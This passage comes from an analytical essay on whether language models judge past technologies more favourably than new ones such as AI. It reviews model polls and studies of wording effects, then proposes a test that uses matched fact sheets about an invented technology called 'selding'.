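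Trabelsi and colleagues calculate that the models exaggerated the real salary advantage of an AI title by about 7 per cent. If models overrate the benefits of AI by as much, some close decisions would change. For example, a 0.38 chance of gaining 10 units is worth 3.8, which is less than a certain loss of 4. Raising the gains by 7 per cent makes them worth about 4.1, so the technology would seem worth adopting. But estimating a salary is very different from judging a social upheaval, and no one has shown that the bias carries over.

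The cause is also unknown. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest three possibilities: models may pick up the excitement in their training text, system prompts tell them they are AI assistants, and people who rate replies prefer ambitious, agreeable answers. Only the system prompt explanation is specific to AI. The other two could also make models too favourable to any technology that enough people are excited about.

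### Gene editing, nuclear power, geoengineering and immortality

Opper's panels also approved of gene editing, within limits. All six models chose "legal and ethical" in *Is genetic editing of human babies to cure or prevent diseases ethical?* Another panel of six agreed unanimously with the statement in *Genetic engineering will improve humanity?*, and Grok 4.20 argued that regulation could manage the risks, as it has in aviation and medicine.

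The models became more restrictive when the question included a worrying consequence and a middle option. Opper's *Should parents be allowed to genetically edit their unborn children* asked about removing hereditary diseases "even if it opens the door to cosmetic genetic selection". All six models chose "only for diseases" over full permission or a ban. Sonar Pro called unrestricted editing premature because it could cause unintended mutations that children would inherit. That kind of risk justifies caution, and citing it is consistent with the first vote, which was only about disease.

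Nuclear power won all five votes in Opper's *There should be more nuclear reactors* and all six in Opper's *We should rely more on nuclear energy*. In the second, Grok 4.1 Fast blamed "outdated fears" for the limited use of nuclear power. The models cited reactors' low emissions and safety record. Reactors have supplied electricity since the 1950s, but that record did not exist when the first ones were proposed. The votes show that models will support expanding a controversial technology once there is evidence about it, but they are little evidence of how models judge an untried one.

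Geoengineering, meaning large-scale intervention in the climate, is closer to an untried technology. It received none of the eight votes in Opper's *What should humanity be doing about climate change?*. Six models chose cutting emissions to net zero with the help of carbon removal, one chose rapid development of clean technology, and one chose market measures such as carbon pricing. Taking no action also received no votes. Each model could pick only one of eight options, so the votes don't show whether any model would also support research into geoengineering as a backup.

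Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, cite earlier research that found chatbots prefer gradual, technocratic solutions to environmental problems, which gives some reason to expect models to avoid radical measures. In their own test, 19 of 31 models scored above the average German on both concern about the environment and beliefs about protecting it. They also found that models shifted their answers towards the views of the person asking, so a mill owner and a displaced weaver might get different assessments of the same machine.

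The models rejected immortality more clearly than anything else in these polls. All four voted "bad" on Opper's *不老不死はいいか?*, which asks in Japanese whether it is good never to age or die. GPT-5.4 wrote that an immortal person would keep losing loved ones and have to adapt to social change forever. Grok 4.20 expected stagnation, overpopulation and boredom. Yet GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had both counted longer lives among the benefits of industrialisation.

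That looks like hindsight asymmetry, but living forever is very different from living to 80 and may bring problems that a doubled lifespan would not. The wording of the question matters here too. When Opper asked models for the best version of immortality, GPT-5.4 favoured permanent youth with a reliable way to end one's life by choice. This removes the fear of being trapped in an endless life but would not prevent overpopulation. Asking about a treatment that doubled life expectancy again, as the consortium forecasts its system will, would be a fairer comparison with the past.

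### How models weigh past and future harms

If models had a double standard, they would excuse past harms as temporary and treat similar harms from new technologies as decisive. There is some evidence that they excuse past harms. Sonar Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast both called the early harms of industrialisation "transitional". Opper's automatic summary exaggerated by attributing that view to the whole panel. GPT-5.4 called the harms real and severe, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that people shouldn't minimise them and that climate change is still a serious consequence.

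Models excused the harms of farming in much the same way. All five models on the panel voted no in Opper's *Is agriculture the worst invention ever?*. The question is loaded, and someone could vote no while believing that farming did enormous harm, so the models' reasons are more informative than their votes. Claude Opus 4.6 described the problems of early farming as growing pains, and Gemini 3.1 Pro called the decline in nutrition temporary.

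Describing hardship as "transitional" can be accurate for a society but badly misleading for the people who live through it. A handloom weaver who was 20 when pay peaked in 1805 was 45 by the time it had fallen by nearly three-quarters. The later rise in wages came too late for most of that weaver's working life. None of the six answers on the Industrial Revolution considered whether gains to later generations could make up for losses to people who never shared in those gains.

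Several models also divided credit and blame in a way that favours technology. GPT-5.4 blamed many of agriculture's later harms on how societies organised power, but credited agriculture itself with making cities, medicine and science possible. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 all argued that the wealth from industrialisation helped to pay for the reforms that reduced its harms. Blaming society for a technology's harms while crediting the technology with helping to reduce them will make almost any technology that people still use seem worthwhile.

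The models didn't approve of every past technology, however. In the debate on agriculture, Claude Opus 4.6 named leaded petrol, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons as worse inventions. Outcome bias would produce this pattern, but Opper had asked about results, and an unbiased answer to that question would produce it too.

The second half of the double standard, that models judge new technologies more harshly, has much less support. Models usually treated AI's risks as manageable, much as they had treated the harms of industrialisation. In one Opper discussion, a model acknowledged that job losses, surveillance and autonomous weapons were serious risks, then argued that people had put electricity, the internet and medicine to good use despite their downsides. Using past successes to support a new technology brings the model's verdicts on past and new technologies closer together, though its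 examples left out harmful technologies such as leaded petrol.

Another model made a similar argument and then withdrew it. In an Opper debate on whether AI had been good for civilisation, it first compared AI with the internet. After reading the other answers, it called its comparison "too complacent", because the internet had also brought mass surveillance and social media addiction. It still judged AI's effect so far to be positive, but now said the verdict depended on regulation and other social choices.

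The models come closest to a double standard in the debate about what kind of future AI will bring. Sonar Pro abandoned a mildly utopian forecast and gave as its reason the other models' concerns, which in its summary included mass job losses "without adequate transitions". The handloom weavers had no adequate transition either, yet Sonar Pro had voted for industrialisation without hesitation. But the AI question asked for a forecast, and a model can predict a bad transition and still judge the result worthwhile.

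## How could a test tell bias from caution and from wording effects?

Models seemed to oppose restraining AI when one poll asked about a pause, but to support it when another asked about regulation that slows AI. If changing the question can reverse a model's apparent position, a measured hindsight asymmetry may also come from the wording, and the model may have no settled view of either technology. Experiments on moral judgment show how large such wording effects can be and how to remove them.

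### How much verdicts change with the wording

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) measured how wording affects models' answers to everyday moral questions. It used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) could blame the narrator, the other side, both or neither, or give no verdict. Another model then rewrote the posts without changing the conflict, which two reviewers confirmed for all 100 of the new versions they checked. In a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions instead of the posts. The table shows how often the verdict changed, averaged over the models.

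| Change | Different verdict (%) |
|---|---|
| None (asking again) | 8.3 |
| Trivial edit, such as a remark about the weather | 7.5 |
| Added remark meant to sway the judge | 10.8 |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3 |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5 |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8 |
| No instructions, free answer | 55.0 |

The last figure is the least certain, because another model sorted the free-text answers into verdicts, and two people who did the same task agreed only 66 per cent of the time.

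Trivial edits changed verdicts no more often than asking again did, but retelling a story in the third person changed 27.3 per cent of verdicts. These changes aren't necessarily mistakes, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a new point of view can subtly change who seems responsible. But they make it harder to compare technologies, because histories describe the power loom in the third person, while questions about proposals often ask what "we" should do.

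Rewriting the post changed 8.9 per cent of the verdicts that had originally blamed the other side, and 54.0 per cent of those that had blamed nobody. Verdicts on a technology whose gains and losses nearly balance would probably also change often with rewording.

The choice of verb can matter even more. In the trolley problem, someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o "Should I pull the lever?", and it said yes 14 per cent of the time. When asked whether pulling the lever is morally permissible, it said yes 99 per cent of the time. Most of its other answers to the first question were refusals or evasions, so the low figure didn't show that it disapproved of pulling the lever. But GPT-4o never endorsed pushing a person off a footbridge to stop the trolley,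 in any of four wordings, so a verdict can also stay the same when the question is reworded.

Himmelreich also found that the answers changed over time. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the first question 30 per cent of the time.

Changing only the labels on the options can reverse a choice, at least in older models. When Oh and Demberg (2025) renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Llama 2 often switched its choice of whom a self-driving car should spare. Research cited in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found that people's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, so a wording effect in a model doesn't by itself show that the model lacks views.

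### What remains after the wording cancels out

A model's "no" can reflect its judgment of the case, a preference for the word "no", or the position of "no" in the list of options. Cheung and colleagues had found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no", but their comparison couldn't show which of these was the cause. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the three using 1.35 million answers to 20 established dilemmas from ten recent models in 23 settings. In each dilemma, one course of action breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Half the questions asked whether the model approved of that action and half asked whether it opposed it, and the order of "yes" and "no" also varied.

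Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest bias with its reasoning switched off. When "yes" was listed first, the model was 91 percentage points less likely to endorse the rule-breaking course if that meant answering "yes" than if it meant answering "no". Huang's figures imply a gap of 49 points when "no" was listed first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, reflects a preference for the word "no", and the other 21 points of the 91-point gap come from a preference for the last option.

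Some models also tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, saying they approved when asked if they approved and opposed when asked if they opposed. Huang isolated this tendency by replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna had a gap of only 8 points in the ordinary comparison, which could be chance, but a pull of 42 points towards affirming. A pull towards the word "no" could have hidden this in the ordinary comparison. With more reasoning, the pull towards affirming fell to 32 and then 22 points.

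Each model still had a fairly stable attitude to each dilemma. Huang estimated these attitudes by asking each model to rate both courses of action in 24 versions of a rating question, with different scales and wordings. On a scale from −1 to 1, a model's attitude to one dilemma typically varied by about 0.14 between versions, while its attitudes to different dilemmas covered most of the scale. The ratings also agreed closely with decisions the models described in their own words (a typical correlation of 0.87, where 1 is perfect). Wording had the most effect where a model's attitude was close to neutral and almost none where it was strong.

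In Huang's experiment, 97.5 per cent of free answers gave a clear decision, whereas free answers had produced the most disagreement on the Reddit posts. The instructions probably explain much of the difference. Huang described two courses of action and asked for a decision, while van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent only the post, and models often replied with sympathy and practical advice. Huang's models were also newer and may have been trained on these dilemmas. It is unknown whether models judge disruptive technologies as consistently, so a test of hindsight asymmetry should first check this by asking about the same technology in several ways.

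### Matched fact sheets for an invented technology

A test could use an invented technology, so that the model can't remember how it turned out. Suppose a fact sheet describes selding, a way of hardening clay into building panels without a kiln, in an imaginary country. Selding will ruin the trade of 50,000 brickmakers. If it succeeds, it will halve the cost of housing within forty years. If it fails, the panels will crumble, and the brickmakers will have lost their trade for nothing. The government's advisers put the chance of success at 60 per cent.

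The sheet has four versions, which form matched pairs:

- Past, outcome known: the government allowed selding sixty years ago, and it succeeded.
- Past, outcome withheld: the government allowed selding sixty years ago, and the sheet stops there.
- Future, outcome stipulated: the government will allow selding next year, and the sheet tells the model to assume that it will succeed, although nobody in the government can know this.
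- Future, outcome unknown: the government will allow selding next year, and the sheet stops there.

The government's decision to allow selding is the same in all four versions, because a recorded decision can sway models, as the refund experiment showed. All four are in the third person. They also cover the same span of years, because histories usually emphasise long-run results, while debates about proposals emphasise the next few years, and *Framing Matters* (2026) treats a switch between short-term and long-term consequences as a framing effect.

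Each model then answers two questions in separate conversations. The first is whether selding turned out well, or will. Being told that selding succeeded should change a model's answer, and that change is not bias. The second is whether the government was right, or will be right, to allow selding given what it knows at the time. The government has the same information in all four versions, so a judgment based only on that information should not change.

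A third question can distinguish hindsight bias from outcome bias. In some sheets, the researcher leaves out the advisers' estimate and asks how likely success looked when the government decided. If the model gives a higher likelihood when told of a success, it shows hindsight bias. If being told of a success raises its approval even when the sheet includes the advisers' estimate, it shows outcome bias. Instructions to ignore the outcome have to be identical throughout, because they can change the answer. In Jhang's experiment with everyday situations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rated a known outcome 3.9 percentage points more likely when the prompt left out such an instruction.

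A model might still associate an invented technology with a real one. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *SocietyBench*, which turned five real news events into forecasting exercises. They replaced the names, moved all the dates by the same amount, and used a disguised event only if none of three other models could identify it. Restoring the real names and dates improved the accuracy of the probability forecasts by only one point out of 100 on average, so recognition may not always matter much. A researcher could still ask several models which real technology selding resembles, and rewrite the sheet if they all named the same one, such as the power loom.

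The questions should also be balanced so that "yes" means the government was right to allow selding in half of them and that it should have banned it in the other half. Suppose a model would approve of selding 60 per cent of the time, but a tendency to answer "no" lowers the rate of "yes" answers by 20 points on either question. Asked whether allowing it was right, the model answers "yes" 40 per cent of the time. Asked whether the government should have banned it, the model answers "no" 80 per cent of the time. Averaging these two approval rates gives the true 60 per cent. But a study that asked only about banning in the past cases and only about allowing in the future cases would report approval of 80 and 40 per cent, a 40-point gap caused entirely by the wording.

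Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, show that this kind of balancing is practical. They gave 22 models 302 moral dilemmas, along with versions that changed one feature, such as making the person in danger a relative. They presented each version in three question forms and two answer orders, and repeated each combination ten times, for 60 answers per version. Most of the shifts they detected in the answers were between 5 and 15 percentage points, about what a change of date might produce.

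### Splitting a 35-point gap

Suppose a model approves of the government's decision at these rates, which are invented:

| | Outcome known or stipulated | Outcome withheld or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 90% | 65% |
| Future | 85% | 55% |

A poll that compared a famous past success with a new proposal would produce only two of the four figures, 90 and 55, which are 35 points apart. The other two figures help to explain this gap, which could arise in two ways.

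If the researcher removes the outcome first, approval of the past decision falls from 90 to 65, and moving the case to the future then lowers it to 55. In this order, knowing the outcome accounts for 25 points and the date for 10. If the researcher changes the date first, approval falls from 90 to 85, and removing the outcome then lowers it to 55, so the outcome accounts for 30 points and the date for 5.

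Both calculations are correct. They differ because knowing the outcome matters more for the future case (30 points) than for the past one (25), so the share assigned to the outcome depends on which case the researcher uses to measure it. If the last figure were 60 instead of 55, the outcome would be worth 25 points and the date 5 in either order. Yao and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in their refund experiment. Changing the recorded decisions from deny to approve raised DeepSeek's approvals by 33.6 points when the past cases were strong and by 44.6 when they were weak, and their headline figure of 39.1 is the average. Averaging the two calculations for selding gives 27.5 points for the outcome and 7.5 for the date. A report should also give both splits, since the average alone doesn't show that they differ.

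The disagreement may also come from measuring approval in percentages, which have little room to rise near 100. Approval of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1, and 65 per cent means odds of about 1.9 to 1. Knowing the outcome multiplies the odds of approval by about 4.8 in the past case and 4.6 in the future one, so the extra 5 points are weak evidence that the model treats a future success differently from a past one.

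Detecting differences this small also requires a lot of data. With 400 independent answers for each version, the 10-point effect of the date would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The 5-point difference between the two splits would have a margin of about 8, so it could easily be chance. A good test would also need many invented technologies, because the result of asking about one fact sheet 400 times might depend on something peculiar to brickmaking. Huang collected 1.35 million answers but calculated the margins of error from at most 18 dilemmas.

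Some sheets should also say that selding failed. With all three versions, a researcher could tell whether success raises approval or failure lowers it, which the surgery experiments couldn't show.

### Varying the risks

A judge who is cautious for good reasons should respond to a technology's risks and ignore its date. A researcher can test this by varying whether the harm is permanent and by offering three answers: allow the technology now, study it first, or reject it permanently.

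Suppose selding has the odds from the earlier option-value example, a 0.8 chance of gaining 100 and a 0.2 chance of permanently losing 300. Waiting for a study is then worth 72, and allowing selding now is worth 20. If the government could undo the harm at a loss of only 5, allowing it now would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 5 = 79, and waiting would still be worth 72. A judge who goes by expected value should wait in the first version and allow selding in the second, whether the decision is sixty years old or still to come. If a model recommends waiting only for future cases, its caution depends on the date.

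Caution could still explain a gap when the sheet doesn't state the risks, because sixty years without a reported disaster is some evidence that selding is safe, and a model could reasonably consider it. The gap should close once the sheet gives the odds of harm and says whether the harm is permanent. If it doesn't, the risks are probably not the reason for it.

Varying the stated odds gives a more exact measure. With the earlier losses of 4 units and possible gains of 10, approval should start at a 0.4 chance of success. A researcher can raise the chance in steps and record where the model's approval passes 50 per cent. If this happens at 0.6 for both dates, the model is cautious but consistent. If it happens at 0.4 for past cases and 0.6 for future ones, future technologies need a chance of success 20 percentage points higher for approval. The order and wording of the answers need especially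 careful balancing here, because wording has the most influence when a model is close to neutral.

To check for status quo bias, some of the past sheets could say that the country stopped using selding when its clay ran out, so that the technology succeeded but is no longer part of anyone's life. Other sheets could say that selding is already spreading and that the government has to act to stop it. A model with omission bias should be more willing to let selding spread than to give permission for it.

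| Explanation | Effect of stating a success | Effect of moving the case to the future | What should close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome bias | Raises approval of the decision | None | Withholding the outcome |
| Status quo bias | None | Lowers approval | Saying that the past technology went out of use |
| Justified caution | None if the sheet states the odds | None if the sheet states the risks | Giving both technologies the same risks |
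| Wording effect | Varies with the question | Varies with the question | Asking the same balanced questions about both |

If the invented approval rates came from balanced questions with stated odds and risks, outcome bias would explain most of the 35-point gap. Status quo bias might explain the 5 to 10 points that depend on the date. Justified caution would explain none of the gap, though it could be a good reason to refuse a real technology with worse risks. A model could have more than one of these tendencies, so the test needs to change one feature at a time.

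### What vintage models and people add

The selding test doesn't need a vintage model, one trained only on text up to a past date, because selding is an invented technology and has no outcome for a model to know. But a model might treat invented technologies fairly and still judge real ones with hindsight. A vintage model whose training text ends in 1930 could help to check this if it were asked about a technology that succeeded later, because it wouldn't know the outcome.

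Comparing a vintage model's verdict directly with a modern model's would be misleading because, as Yakura and colleagues point out, no available modern model differs from a vintage one only in its training cutoff. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (2026), which compares current models with one trained on text from before 2020, similarly warns that differences in quality make the contrast less clear.

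A researcher could reduce the problem by giving each model two fact sheets, one for the real technology and one for an invented technology with the same costs, benefits and odds. Suppose the modern model approves of the real one 80 per cent of the time and the invented one 60 per cent, while the vintage model's figures are 55 and 50. The gap is 20 points for the modern model and 5 for the vintage model, which can't know how the technology turned out. The vintage model's gap is perhaps there because one sheet is more appealing. The 15-point difference between the gaps is an estimate of what later knowledge adds when the modern model recognises the real technology. This estimate includes the effect of familiarity as well as hindsight, and it is reliable only if the weaker model understands both sheets equally well.

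People should judge the selding sheets too, with each person seeing only one version. Sauter and Schirmer did this with 132 people and 20 of their dilemmas. People's choices changed most, by 12.2 percentage points, when the person in danger was someone close to them, while most models responded most strongly to a statement of the benefits. A model that agreed with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily change its answers in the same cases. Similar approval rates therefore wouldn't show that a model shares people's asymmetry, so the researcher would have to compare the gaps between versions.

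If people and models both approved of past selding more than future selding, the models might have learned this preference from human writing. If the models did but people didn't, chatbot training would be a likelier cause. Comparing a chatbot with the same model before its chatbot training, as Cheung and colleagues did, would help distinguish these causes. In either case, the human answers wouldn't show which judgments are correct, because people have the same biases the test is meant to detect.

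### What the test can't settle

Even a model with consistent answers could be wrong. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), further training made a model's moral verdicts less likely to change with the order of the options, and the share that did fell from 14.3 to 6.6 per cent. But the share of cases in which the model accepted the user's framing of a problem rose from 5.2 to 7.5 per cent. Similarly, a model could give the same verdict on all four versions of the selding sheet because all four make the brickmakers' losses sound trivial.

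The past and future versions can't be perfectly matched. If selding is sixty years old, the model can infer that the country survived it, even if the sheet doesn't say so. A model may also discount a stipulated future success, which would lower approval in that version for reasons unrelated to the date. The researcher can ask the model what it assumed, but its explanation may not reveal what influenced its answer.

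People who accept moral luck believe that the results of a decision should count when we judge it. Approval rates also can't show whether this view is right. Asking about the decision "given what the government knew" sets it aside without refuting it.

The hardest problem is knowing whether any two real technologies are alike in the ways that matter. Selding has the same drawbacks and odds in every version because the researcher wrote them. Like the power loom, the consortium's system ruins a skilled trade, takes time to bring benefits and may not succeed. But it differs in how fast it could spread and how many countries might adopt it at once, and perhaps in what could go wrong. Deciding which differences matter requires a theory of why some technologies turn out well, and there have been few comparable upheavals to test one on. So if a model treats both versions of selding alike but approves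 of the loom and refuses the consortium, it may be right, or it may be misjudging how similar the two are.
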